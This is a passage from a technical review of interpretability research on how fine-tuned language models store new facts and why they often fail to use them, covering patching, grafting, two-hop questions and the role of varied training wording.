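Mixing weights can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the fact. Some mixtures put most of their probability on punctuation or common words such as "the", perhaps because the combined vectors are unlike anything either model normally produces. In Gemma, grafting just the output matrices and MLPs worked better than grafting whole layers, which is hard to explain if accuracy measures only how much of the fact the graft transfers. A low score for one position is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a mixture may contain the fact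 but fail to output it.

### Being able to use a route and using it

A graft at the final token shows that the new weights there can produce the answer without an enriched name, but not that they do so in the intact fine-tuned model, where the name is also enriched. In that model, the answer may come mainly through one route, with the other as a backup.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give direct evidence of such backups in larger models, though for facts from pretraining. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for sets of layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B through which Merkel's name had to pass for the model to answer "German". To test a set, they replaced the vectors at her name in all other layers with those of another person, such as Bill Gates, so that these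 layers could contribute nothing about Merkel. They then kept only sets in which every layer was necessary.

Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked, which was longer and reached deeper into the network than the set the model relied on in a normal run. All these paths concern the entity's name, so the experiment doesn't compare enrichment with final-token recall. It does show that an intervention can reveal a working route the model doesn't ordinarily depend on, and a successful graft could do the same.

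It also lowers the chance that redundancy is specific to small models. The largest model in the grafting experiments had 2.8 billion weights, so it is still unknown whether the balance between the name and the final token stays the same at larger sizes.

### Does final-token recall depend on the wording?

The table of predictions in the previous section assumed that a model might recall a fact written at the final token only when asked questions like those in training. Weight grafting hasn't tested this, because the test prompts resembled the training templates. Each prompt asked for a single fact about an actor under the usual name, with no aliases or two-hop questions. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) has since used another method, self-patching, to study two-hop questions after fine-tuning.

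The closest evidence on changes of wording comes from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, on invented capitals in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The fine-tuned model completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the countries tested, but it never produced the right answer when given the list entry "- Capital of X:".

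They then reran the failing prompt but replaced the layer 4 vector at its final token with the one from the working prompt. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement reduced accuracy on the working prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect.

The new vector must have changed how the later layers at the final token retrieved the capital. It couldn't have contained the answer itself, because vectors from prompts about a different country (95.1%) and about a currency (94.6%) worked almost as well. Most of this effect came from a single direction in the model's vector space, the difference between prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon.

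This is what we would expect if the new weights act at the final token and respond only when the vector there resembles the one from training. But we would also expect it if the fact were written at the name in a form that the model can extract only for certain questions. Swapping the name's vector between two wordings can't rule this out, since both vectors could contain the fact. The second explanation is harder to dismiss because the model was from the Pythia family, one of the two in which final-token recall alone did poorly.

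Another experiment by Jang and colleagues somewhat favours the first explanation. They kept the training sentences the same but shifted the vector at the final token towards the one a different wording would produce, then removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, although the model had never read the new facts in that form and the shift came from other wordings. The model had evidently learned to produce each capital in response to the vector at the final token during training.

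Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, answered 60.3% of the list entries correctly without any intervention, so Pythia's complete failure probably overstates how closely a current model would tie a fact to its wording. Applying weight grafting to these same prompts would be a more decisive test. If fine-tuned weights at the country's name let the original model complete "- Capital of X:", the fact must be available at the name, and the problem must be in how the fine-tuned model reads it.

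## Why a fact stored on the entity may still go unused

If fine-tuning teaches a model that Mark Twain was born in Dublin by adding Dublin to the vector at "Mark Twain", the model may still be unable to use that fact to name the river that flows through his birthplace. The information may appear at the wrong layer, or in a form that later layers can't process as a city.

### Memorizing facts without being able to combine them

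Dai and colleagues measured how often fine-tuned models can use the facts they have memorized. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models correctly answered at most 6% of the questions about single facts. Two of the training facts were that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The matching test question, "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?", does not name the gene.

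After 50 passes over 1,000 facts, the models recalled 97 to 99.8% of them but answered only 5 to 18% of the two-hop questions. They answered 77 to 98% of the questions that asked what two facts have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. The answer to such a question is a word the model has already learned to produce for each drug separately.

Two-hop accuracy stayed between 8 and 18% regardless of the number of biomedical facts (100 to 10,000) or the size of the Llama model (1 to 8 billion weights). Teaching a model only the facts behind a single question raised accuracy to 30–33% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and to as much as 61% when training changed all the weights. These runs were also scored more leniently, since an answer only had to contain the right name.

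Models also struggle to combine facts from pretraining when they can't write out intermediate steps, so fine-tuning doesn't explain all of this gap. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, although they knew every fact involved. With the facts in the prompt, they correctly answered at least 94%. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability barely emerges in models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, even for simple questions about birth years. But fine-tuning adds a further loss. In Shi's experiments, models combined their original facts 51 to 54% of the time, but only about 30% of the time when fine-tuning had replaced the first fact.

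### Self-patching, step by step

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the model, Dai and colleagues copied vectors between layers of the same fine-tuned model. They call this self-patching, and it works as follows:

1. Run the two-hop question and record the vectors at the first entity's tokens ("embryo" in the example) after every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but at layer j replace the vectors at those tokens with the ones recorded at layer i.
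3. Let the model continue from there and check whether it now gives the right answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers i and j.

When i is later than j, the entity's vector passes through the layers in between a second time, as in Biran and colleagues' back-patching. When i is earlier, those layers contribute nothing at that position. When the two are equal, nothing changes.

Self-patching raised two-hop accuracy from 8–18% to 32–54% on the biomedical questions and from 5–8% to 18–31% on the academic ones. The method only moves vectors the model itself produced, so it can't supply a fact the model lacks.

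Dai and colleagues also repeated the scan during training. In some runs, the model eventually learned to answer the two-hop question without help. In 73% of these runs for a Llama model and 63% for a Qwen model, some pair of different layers already produced the full answer when the model first memorized the facts. Without patching, the models could answer only 12% and 5% of the questions at that point. As training continued, more pairs of layers worked, until the model no longer needed the patch. In the unsuccessful runs this spread stopped too soon. Dai and colleagues suggest that once a model recalls the training facts with near certainty, the training loss is too small to change it any further. (They also designed a loss that keeps pulling the entity's middle-layer vector towards a later one.)

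The most effective patches moved vectors into the middle layers. Many came from late layers, where the entity representation is most enriched. Others came from early layers, which is harder to explain. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores new facts in both early and late layers but combines them in the middle layers. However, a patch from an early layer to a middle one also leaves out whatever the skipped layers would have added, so it may work by removing interference. Patches into late layers never helped, presumably because the final token had already drawn its information from the name.

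### What a successful patch can show

Patching worked best at the entity's name. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorized the facts but never learned to answer the two-hop question, patching the name scored 0.64 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Patching the end-of-sequence position scored 0.40, the words for either relation 0.20, and a random position 0.14.

This doesn't quite show that the fact itself is stored on the name. "Embryo" is the last word of the example question, so its vector can contain information from the whole question, including both relations. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by copying the entity's vector from the question that asks only about the first fact and doesn't mention the second relation. Largely the same pairs of layers worked (the correlation was 0.80), so the useful information was already present when the model recalled the single fact.

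The recovery rates are upper limits, as they were for back-patching, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers gave the correct answer. Qwen2.5-3B, which reached 54%, has 36 layers, so there were 1,296 pairs to try on each question, and the experimenters picked out the successful one by checking its output against the correct answer.

A control with vectors from unrelated questions raised the same model's accuracy from 11% to only 18%, so disturbing the network at random isn't enough. But this control copied each vector only into the layer it came from, which allowed 36 attempts per question instead of 1,296, so we can't tell how many of the recoveries came from the larger number of attempts. Asking the model to reason in two written steps gave 29%, better than the control but well below self-patching.

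### The form that the second hop can use

Shi tested more directly whether the second hop still works after fine-tuning. Suppose a model has learned that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and the question asks for the head of state of "the country of citizenship of" that person. Shi took the original model's vector for "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of the phrase describing the country, which in this wording is the person's name. Shi inserted it at one layer, chosen from the range where the model reads the bridge entity.

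This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% after each fine-tuning method he compared. The original model combined its own facts in 51% of these questions. Accuracy was at most 20% with the old country or an unrelated entity in the same place. So the fine-tuned model could still find Japan's head of state once it had a suitable representation of Japan.

Unlike self-patching, this experiment supplies the correct bridge entity from outside, so it can't show that the fine-tuned model had stored the new fact at the name. Shi's measurements suggest that it mostly hadn't, at least in this form. At layer 24 of 28, the vector at the end of the phrase was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before training and only 38% after, although the fine-tuned model produced the new fact correctly almost every time. A model can evidently learn to output "Japan" without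 forming the representation of Japan that its later layers use to look up facts about the country.

The same bridge vector also works only if it is present in early enough layers. Shi found that inserting it at layers 2 to 10 of the original Qwen model worked almost as well as naming the country in the question, but inserting it at late layers didn't work.

The second fact can cause a separate problem if it is also new, as it was in Dai and colleagues' experiments. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* shows this in a small transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of them as part of two-hop questions. It learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had been the second hop of a question in training. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, however long the training lasted.

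The difference comes from what the upper layers have been trained to do. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5 of 8, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity and have to look up the second fact. Extra training on this second lookup, with internal vectors instead of words as input, greatly improved results on the failing cases. This may be why moving a vector from a late layer back to the middle layers can help with newly learned facts, as back-patching did with facts from pretraining.

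### Early layers for the first hop, late layers for the second

If depth matters this much, training only certain layers should change which questions a model can answer. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt tested this on the 32-layer model OLMo-7B in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024). They fine-tuned the model on 20 facts about invented people, then asked two-hop questions that combined each new fact with one it had already learned.

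In one dataset, the model needed the new fact for the first of two reasoning steps. It learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". In the other dataset, it needed the new fact for the second step, after learning that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and being asked to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensō-ji temple.

The experimenters measured the rank of the correct answer among all the answers in the dataset. A rank of 0 means the model ranked the correct answer above every alternative, and guessing gives a rank of about 9.5. They then kept some layers at their original weights during fine-tuning.

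| Layers kept at their original weights | Rank when the new fact comes first | Rank when the new fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly, with a rank of 0.00. Testing only recall of the single fact would therefore not have distinguished a model that could use it as a first hop from one that could use it only as a second hop. The ROME edits that He and colleagues made at different depths in GPT-J show a similar trade-off.

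Feng and colleagues explain these results with what they call extractive structures, which are made up of three kinds of network components. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the prompt into an input that activates the stored fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the answer. Fine-tuning doesn't have to change the upstream and downstream components in any important way, but the model can't use the fact without them.

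To find the informative components, they estimated how much each component's new weights would help on their own:

informative score of C = R(original model with fine-tuned weights in C) − R(original model)

C is one MLP or attention head at one token position, and R is the log probability of the correct answer. For a downstream component, they kept its original weights, gave it the input it would receive after fine-tuning, and estimated how much its new output raised R. For an upstream component, they estimated how much more the model depended on its output once the later layers had their fine-tuned weights. All three scores are linear approximations, so they locate effects better than they measure their size.

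When the new fact came first, the informative scores were highest in the early and middle MLPs at the person's name, and the downstream components were late MLPs and attention heads at the final token. When the new fact came second, the early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name were upstream components that supplied the city. Late MLPs at the final token stored the new fact, and some late attention heads there stored part of it. Nief and colleagues identified the same two places, and Feng and colleagues' results show that each serves a different kind of two-hop question.

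Ordinary fine-tuning used both places, but unequally. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained all layers and then reset some of them. Resetting the first 24 layers damaged recall of where people live (rank 5.10), but resetting the last 8 left it intact. So the late layers could learn these facts by themselves, but relied on the earlier ones when all layers were trained.

These results are more favourable to fine-tuning than Shi's, and several differences could explain why. Feng and colleagues' invented people had no old facts to overwrite, and ranking the right answer among about 20 options is easier than producing it freely. They also chose the learning rate at which generalization was most reliable. At a rate about three times higher, the model still learned the facts but did clearly worse on their implications. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same patterns more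 weakly and were more sensitive to the training settings.

### How a model learns to use stored facts

Fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" does not train a model to name the language John Doe speaks. If the model can do so anyway, earlier training must have prepared it. Feng and colleagues propose that this preparation happens when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. The model can memorize the consequence separately, but it can also learn to derive it from the stored fact, and what it learns this way will work for other facts stored the same way.

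If this is right, the order of the training data should matter. To test this, they invented a rule that no model could already know. They assigned each city a random animal, so if Tokyo's was the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on facts and implications for 80 names, then on facts alone for 20 new names, and tested it on the implications for the new names. The model did much worse when it had seen all the implications for the first 80 names before the facts than when it had seen the facts first or the two mixed together, though it had learned the training sentences in all three cases. Even with the implications first, it did somewhat better than before, so some other mechanism must also contribute.

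A second experiment tried to isolate the learned skill. Feng and colleagues trained the model first on the facts and then on the implications, and subtracted the weights after the first stage from those after the second. They added this difference to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people:

new weights = weights trained on reassigned facts + (weights after facts and implications − weights after facts)

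They call this grafting too, but unlike Nief and colleagues' method, it changes the weights at every token. If the difference contained only a list of people and animals, the second model should have given the original animals. If it contained the step from "Tokyo" to "tiger", the model should have given the animals that matched the reassigned cities.

The second prediction was mostly correct. The average rank of the animals matching the reassigned cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that added the difference from a model trained on the implications alone, the rank was 8.38. The original animals also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the model had also memorized some of the pairs. The other three models transferred more of the original pairs than OLMo did, which suggests they relied more on memorization.

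A model can therefore use a fine-tuned fact only if it stores the fact in a form that its existing extractive structures can read. This is consistent with Shi's result, where the model could still look up facts about Japan, but fine-tuning had not put Japan in the form that lookup required.

### Active and inert facts

Models also differ in how well they can use facts from pretraining, even when they recall those facts equally well. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact active if it supports generalization beyond its own recall. A fact is inert in a given task if the model can recall it but can't build on it.

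To measure this, they created new relations by relabelling old ones. For example, they took the relation between a place and its continent and replaced each continent with a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on sentences about a fictional book, such as "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", that mentioned neither continents nor the rule. Finally, they tested whether the model also gave the crab as the answer for European places that were not in the training sentences, which it could only do by using what it had already learned about those places.

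They compared the results with how easily a simple classifier could read the original answer from the entity's name before fine-tuning. For each relation, they took the pretrained model's vector at the last token of the name, reduced it to 16 numbers z, and fitted a linear probe:

probabilities of the answers = softmax(Wz + b)

The matrix W and vector b give each answer a score that is a weighted sum of the 16 numbers, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The probe's accuracy on entities outside its training data, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, measures how linearly readable the relation is.

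Mehri and Schütze tested 70 relations on eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned its training sentences perfectly, but generalization varied widely between relations. Within each model, linear readability correlated with generalization at r = 0.87 to 0.92. Recall of the original relation correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74, and much of that correlation arose because models tend to recall readable relations well. Linear readability remained a good predictor (0.70 to 0.82) after they controlled jointly for recall, the number of answers, the number of training entities and how often the entities appear in pretraining text. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories made almost no difference in the one model where they tried it.

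Some of the models' mistakes also matched the probe's answers, though most had some other explanation. A model that assigns the zebra to Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The probe's three most probable answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors. For the three answers the pretrained model itself preferred, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

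The high correlation is less surprising given that the probe and the fine-tuned model solve nearly the same problem. Both learn to sort entities into groups from the same examples, and we test both on other entities. This suggests that fine-tuning behaves much like fitting a linear classifier to the entity representation. It would also explain why a model can recall a fact easily but fail to use it when learning a different relation. The model may retrieve the fact only when prompted for it, for example through the fact-storing attention heads that Geva and colleagues found. The fact may then not be readable at the entity's name, where training on the other relation could use it.

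These results are correlations across relations, because Mehri and Schütze didn't change how readable a relation was to see what effect that had. The facts the models built on also all came from pretraining, so the results don't show whether a fact becomes active when fine-tuning or an editor inserts it at the name, though the same method could test this.

### False implications

A model that generalizes from crab emblems is applying a made-up rule. The same ability can produce false statements about real people. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns that Raul lives in France. If other people in the training data live in France and speak French, the model infers that Raul speaks French. If they live in France and code in Java, it infers that Raul codes in Java.

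Huang and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They divided invented people into five groups, and everyone in a group shared one fact, such as a city. For 20% of the people, the training data also included a second fact that the group shared. The researchers then tested whether the models assigned the second fact to the other 80%. When it was the language spoken in the city, the models almost always ranked the correct answer first among ten candidates (average rank 0.00 to 0.13, where 0 is first).

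Unrelated facts carried over less reliably. A model that had learned only which five candidates fit the question would average a rank of 2. For countries and programming languages, the average rank was 0.15 in OLMo-7B but 3.63 in Qwen-2-7B, and for sports and kinds of music it ranged from 0.17 to 1.28. Some results, such as 1.84 for professions and colours in OLMo, are barely better than guessing within the right category. Others clearly show that a model had learned the accidental pattern, often from as few as four people per group.

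They also proved why this can happen in a much simpler model with a single attention layer. In this model, a matrix M determines how strongly each person and each relation favours each answer:

score of answer a = M(a, person) + M(a, relation)

If training adjusts M directly, it tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The training data doesn't include which language Raul codes in, so in this solution the entries linking him to programming languages don't favor any of them, and the model can do no better than chance.

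Transformers instead compute M as the product of two matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix of an attention head. Training these as separate matrices favours an M with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This norm is low when M repeats a few patterns. Giving Raul the same pattern as other people in France, including their preference for Java, therefore adds less to the norm than giving him one of his own.

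Under certain regularity conditions, Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound for the gap between the score of the implied answer and that of any other:

gap ≥ min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

Here m_train is the number of people in a group whose second fact is in the training data, and m_test is the number whose second fact is missing. If the training data includes the second fact for one person in a group of four, the gap for the other three is at least √(1/3), or about 0.58, compared with the gap of 1 that the solution guarantees for the training facts. In an experiment with 20 groups of four, the model with two matrices inferred all the missing facts, and the model with one matrix inferred none. The bound depends only on the ratio of m_train to m_test, so it is the same for French and for Java.

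## Why varied wording ties a fact to the entity's name

Fine-tuned models often memorize a fact without being able to use it, partly because of how the training texts are worded. A model learns a fact by predicting it from the words before it. If those words always include the same details besides the entity's name, the model can rely on those details instead of the name. When the texts vary the wording and order of the facts, the same details no longer always come before the fact, which leaves the name as the best cue.

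### Two biographies of one person

Anya Briar Forger is an invented person from Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, the founding study of this effect, which Allen-Zhu and Li published in 2023. Shortened to three facts, two biographies of her might read:

- Biography A: "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. She studied at MIT. She worked at Meta."
- Biography B: "Anya Briar Forger built her career at Meta. Her birthday is October 2, 1996. She is an MIT graduate."

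Suppose a model trains only on biography A, where Anya's name, birth date and university all come before "Meta". The study uses 67,200 possible birth dates and 300 possible universities, so even among 100,000 people, only about one in 200 shares both with somebody else. The rule "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta" therefore predicts the text almost as well as a rule based on Anya's name. As a result, training does little to favor the name, which is also further from "Meta" in the text.

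The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains neither the date nor the university. A model that learned the rule about those details can recite the biography perfectly and still fail to answer the question.

Biography B changes which cues are available before "Meta":

| Cue | Available in A | Available in B |
|---|---|---|
| Anya's name | Yes | Yes |
| Her birth date | Yes | No |
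| Her university | Yes | No |
| The words "worked at" | Yes | No |

Only the name works as a cue for the fact in both texts. If B had changed the wording of A but kept its order, the date and the university would still have worked as cues, so we should expect reordering to matter more than rewording. A model could also memorize a separate rule for each text, but it would then need another rule for every new version, whereas a single association with the name covers them all.

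### 100,000 invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography had one sentence for each of six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

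When trained on one biography per person, with the attributes always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, the only attribute that always came straight after the name, getting 33% right. It averaged about 5% on the other five attributes, and some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since always answering "New York" gets nearly 14% of the work cities right. A model more than five times larger did no better, even after training on each biography 1,350 times.

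Changing the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Reordering helped more than rewording, and doing both helped most. Translating the biographies into French also raised accuracy, to about 40%.

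Using one random order per person made the results worse, probably because each person still had only one text. The preceding details still identified the person, and the birth date no longer had its fixed place after the name. The order therefore has to vary between texts about the same person, not just from one person to the next.

### Reading the attributes from the name

Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers on the model's last-layer vectors to find where the attributes became available. They kept the model's weights fixed, except for a small adjustment to the token embeddings (the starting vectors).

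One set of classifiers read the vectors at six positions in a biography, each just before one of the attributes. With one fixed biography per person, accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until the position directly before the employer, where it rose to nearly 100%. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifiers identified all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy at the first position, where the model had seen the name and a few words such as "was born on" but none of the attributes.

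Repeating the full name had a similar effect. When each person had two reworded biographies in the standard order, the employer was readable at the first position for 3% of people. Replacing "she" or "he" with the full name in every sentence raised this to 99.6%. The name then came shortly before every attribute, which may have made it an easier cue than the details in earlier sentences.

The classifiers also detected shortcuts between attributes. In one dataset, the birth date always came before the birth city, although the order of other parts of the biography varied. The classifiers could then read the city much more easily after the birth date had appeared, even when each person had several differently worded biographies. Similarly, a model that reads text in both directions could fill in a missing city such as "Bellevue" from the state abbreviation "WA" next to it and learn little about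 the person.

A second set of classifiers took only a person's name, placed between start and end tokens, as input. Their accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. If the attributes weren't readable from the name after pretraining, fine-tuning on questions didn't make them accessible.

Of the experiments on varied wording, this one comes closest to measuring where a fact is stored. The second set of classifiers took as input the last-layer vector at the end token, which comes after the name. An attribute could have reached that vector through enrichment of the name, or the layers at the end token could have retrieved it there. The results therefore show that the name alone is enough to make the attribute available, but not which weights supplied it.

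### Learning from other people's biographies

The model doesn't need varied texts about every person. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Their attributes also became easier to read from their names. With more natural biographies written by a language model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

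Varied texts strengthen individual facts and also seem to teach the model a general way of storing biographical facts, which it then applies to people it has read about only once. The texts have to be similar in form, though, because replacing the celebrity biographies with general text from Wikipedia and books didn't produce this benefit.

Including questions in pretraining can have a similar effect. When the model trained on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one fixed biography. A question contains the name and none of the other attributes, so it rules out the same shortcuts as a reordered biography. The model first learned the answers for people whose questions it had seen, and only later connected this knowledge with the biographies.

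### Variety without extra repetition

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies but generated a new one each time a person appeared. They had 25 templates for each attribute and tested the model on templates it hadn't seen for that person. Random ordering was again crucial, and some variety in the templates was also necessary.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated variety from repetition more strictly by replacing language with artificial sequences. Each fact was a source token and a target token, inserted into a background of random tokens. Ten templates determined the pattern of the background and the positions of the two tokens. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in while keeping its number of appearances about the same. They then tested a small four-layer model on pairings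 of fact and template that it had not seen.

When the positions differed between templates, the model made severe errors on facts it had seen in only one or two templates. Longer training didn't fix these errors at the lowest level of variety. When only the background differed, low variety delayed learning but didn't prevent it, presumably because the model could use the fixed positions to locate the facts. This supports the view that order matters in the biographies, since reordering a biography also changes where a fact appears relative to the name.

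Wide variety can also slow learning. After 3,000 training steps, facts with an intermediate number of templates did best, though facts with the most templates had caught up by 16,000 steps. A developer with little training time may therefore do better with a moderate number of templates.

Behnia and colleagues also tested which parts of the model low variety had affected. They transferred components from a model trained on varied data into a new model, froze them, and trained the rest with each fact in only one template. Recall in unseen templates improved when they transferred the output layer with either the token embeddings or the attention patterns, but not when they transferred the output layer alone. The failure therefore involved both how the model processed the source token and how it produced the answer, so a change at the name can't fully explain it.

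### How attention settles on the name

Training changes each weight according to how it affected the prediction. Weights that act at Anya's name can affect the prediction of "Meta" only if attention carries information from the name to the point of prediction. Once attention does this regularly, errors in the prediction can train the layers at the name to add her employer. Zucchet and colleagues proposed that models take so long to start learning individual facts because attention must first learn to carry this information.

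The models first learned which answers were common, such as which cities many people lived in. They then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they began to learn facts about individuals. During the pause, attention to the name increased at the positions where the model had to predict an attribute.

To test whether this attention mattered, they trained a reference model and saved it at several stages. They then trained new models, each using the attention patterns from one saved version. A new model learned facts without a pause when its patterns came from after the reference model's pause. Patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 steps worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the attention went mostly to words indicating the type of attribute and too little went to the name.

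These experiments show that good attention patterns speed up the learning of facts. The evidence that they do so through attention to the name is weaker, because it comes from observing the patterns rather than changing only the attention to the name. The biographies also all varied in wording, so the results don't show how attention develops when the wording is fixed.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, compared the two cases and developed a theory of the difference. They analysed a one-layer model in which z(s) is the attention to token s and y(o, s) is how strongly that token supports answer o. They prove that the following quantity stays constant during training:

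a · z(s)² − b · Σₒ y(o, s)²

The positive constants a and b depend on the learning rates. A token therefore gains attention as its associations with particular answers become stronger. The tokens of a name occur with relatively few employers, so they can become strongly associated with those employers. Words such as "worked at" occur with hundreds of employers and are of little use for predicting which one comes next. Wang and colleagues conclude that tokens associated with a wide range of answers receive less attention, and that varied texts widen this range for the words of a template.

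In trained one-layer models, attention had a strong negative correlation (below −0.8) with an index of this diversity. Two larger models, with the architectures of Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, were then trained on either one or five biographies per person. In the training texts, both models predicted the first token of an answer with about 95 to 96% accuracy whether they had trained on one biography or five, but they completed whole answers much less often after one (9% and 51%) than after five (82% and 84%). In new wordings, their first-token accuracy was 94.7% and 95.1% after five biographies, but only 15.4% and 13.8% after one. For an example person, attention to the name, averaged over layers, was also higher in the models trained on five biographies.

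The theory explains only part of this difference. If thousands of people share each template, its words already occur with most employers when each person has one biography, so four more biographies per person can't much widen the range of employers each word occurs with. The theory also treats tokens separately and leaves out earlier attributes, but the most useful shortcut in a fixed biography is a combination of attributes, such as a birth date and a university.

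### A proof that does not rely on the name

A second theory explains the benefit of rewording differently. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, studied a model that first learns facts in several phrasings, such as "was born in" and "hails from". Fine-tuning then teaches it to answer questions about some of the facts. Under certain conditions, they prove a limit on the share of wrong answers about the remaining facts:

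error ≤ |R| · exp(−nK² / (2|R|²))

Here n is the number of fine-tuning questions, K is the number of phrasings for each frequently mentioned fact, and |R| is the number of possible phrasings for the relation. If |R| is 50 and n is 2,000, the error is at most about 0.2% with five phrasings per fact. With only one phrasing per fact, the formula gives no useful limit at 2,000 questions, and a limit of 0.2% would take 50,000 questions.

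In this model, pretraining ties each fact to the phrasings in which it appeared, and fine-tuning teaches the model to treat the question format like those phrasings. A question about a fact with five phrasings connects the format to all five, so fine-tuning soon connects it to most of the phrasings used for other facts. The stored fact doesn't have to move from the relation words to the name. After pretraining, the model gives the two similar amounts of attention, within a factor of two.

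Xu and Chen trained GPT-2 models on facts about film directors and found that accuracy rose with both the number of phrasings and the number of questions, as their theory predicts. But the theory assumes that each training text contains only one fact. This leaves the model no other attributes to use as shortcuts, so the proof can explain why rewording helps but not why the order of facts in a biography matters.

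Neither proof can show that varied texts cause enrichment, because both use a model with one layer. Such a model has only one attention step, so it can't use an MLP to add an employer to the name and then carry the result to the final token. The evidence that facts become available at the name comes from the probes in deeper models.

### Fine-tuning models that have already read varied text

Allen-Zhu and Li's near-zero results come from models trained only on the biographies. Developers usually update a model already trained on varied texts about many people, and training on a single wording of a new fact can then work much better.

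Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, continued training two pretrained models on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had either one text or three paraphrases, with the same number of training steps. They tested the models directly and again after training them on questions about half the people.

| Model and stage | One text | Three paraphrases |
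|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 1.5B, before training on questions | 7.1% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 2 1.5B, after training on questions | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, before training on questions | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, after training on questions | 89.6% | 94.2% |

The 89.6% for LLaMA is much higher than the 9.7% for models trained from scratch. The celebrity effect is a plausible reason, since pretraining could have taught LLaMA to store new biographical facts with the name. But the LLaMA experiments also used larger models and had a hundred times fewer people to learn about.

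Another result doesn't fit the explanation based on cues. Zhu and colleagues kept the single text but varied its formatting, for example by adding quotation marks, indentation or extra spaces. The words stayed in the same order, so every shortcut was still available, yet Qwen's accuracy before training on questions rose from 7.1% to 24.3%, almost as high as with three paraphrases. Varied texts may therefore help partly by keeping the model from overfitting to one exact sequence of tokens.

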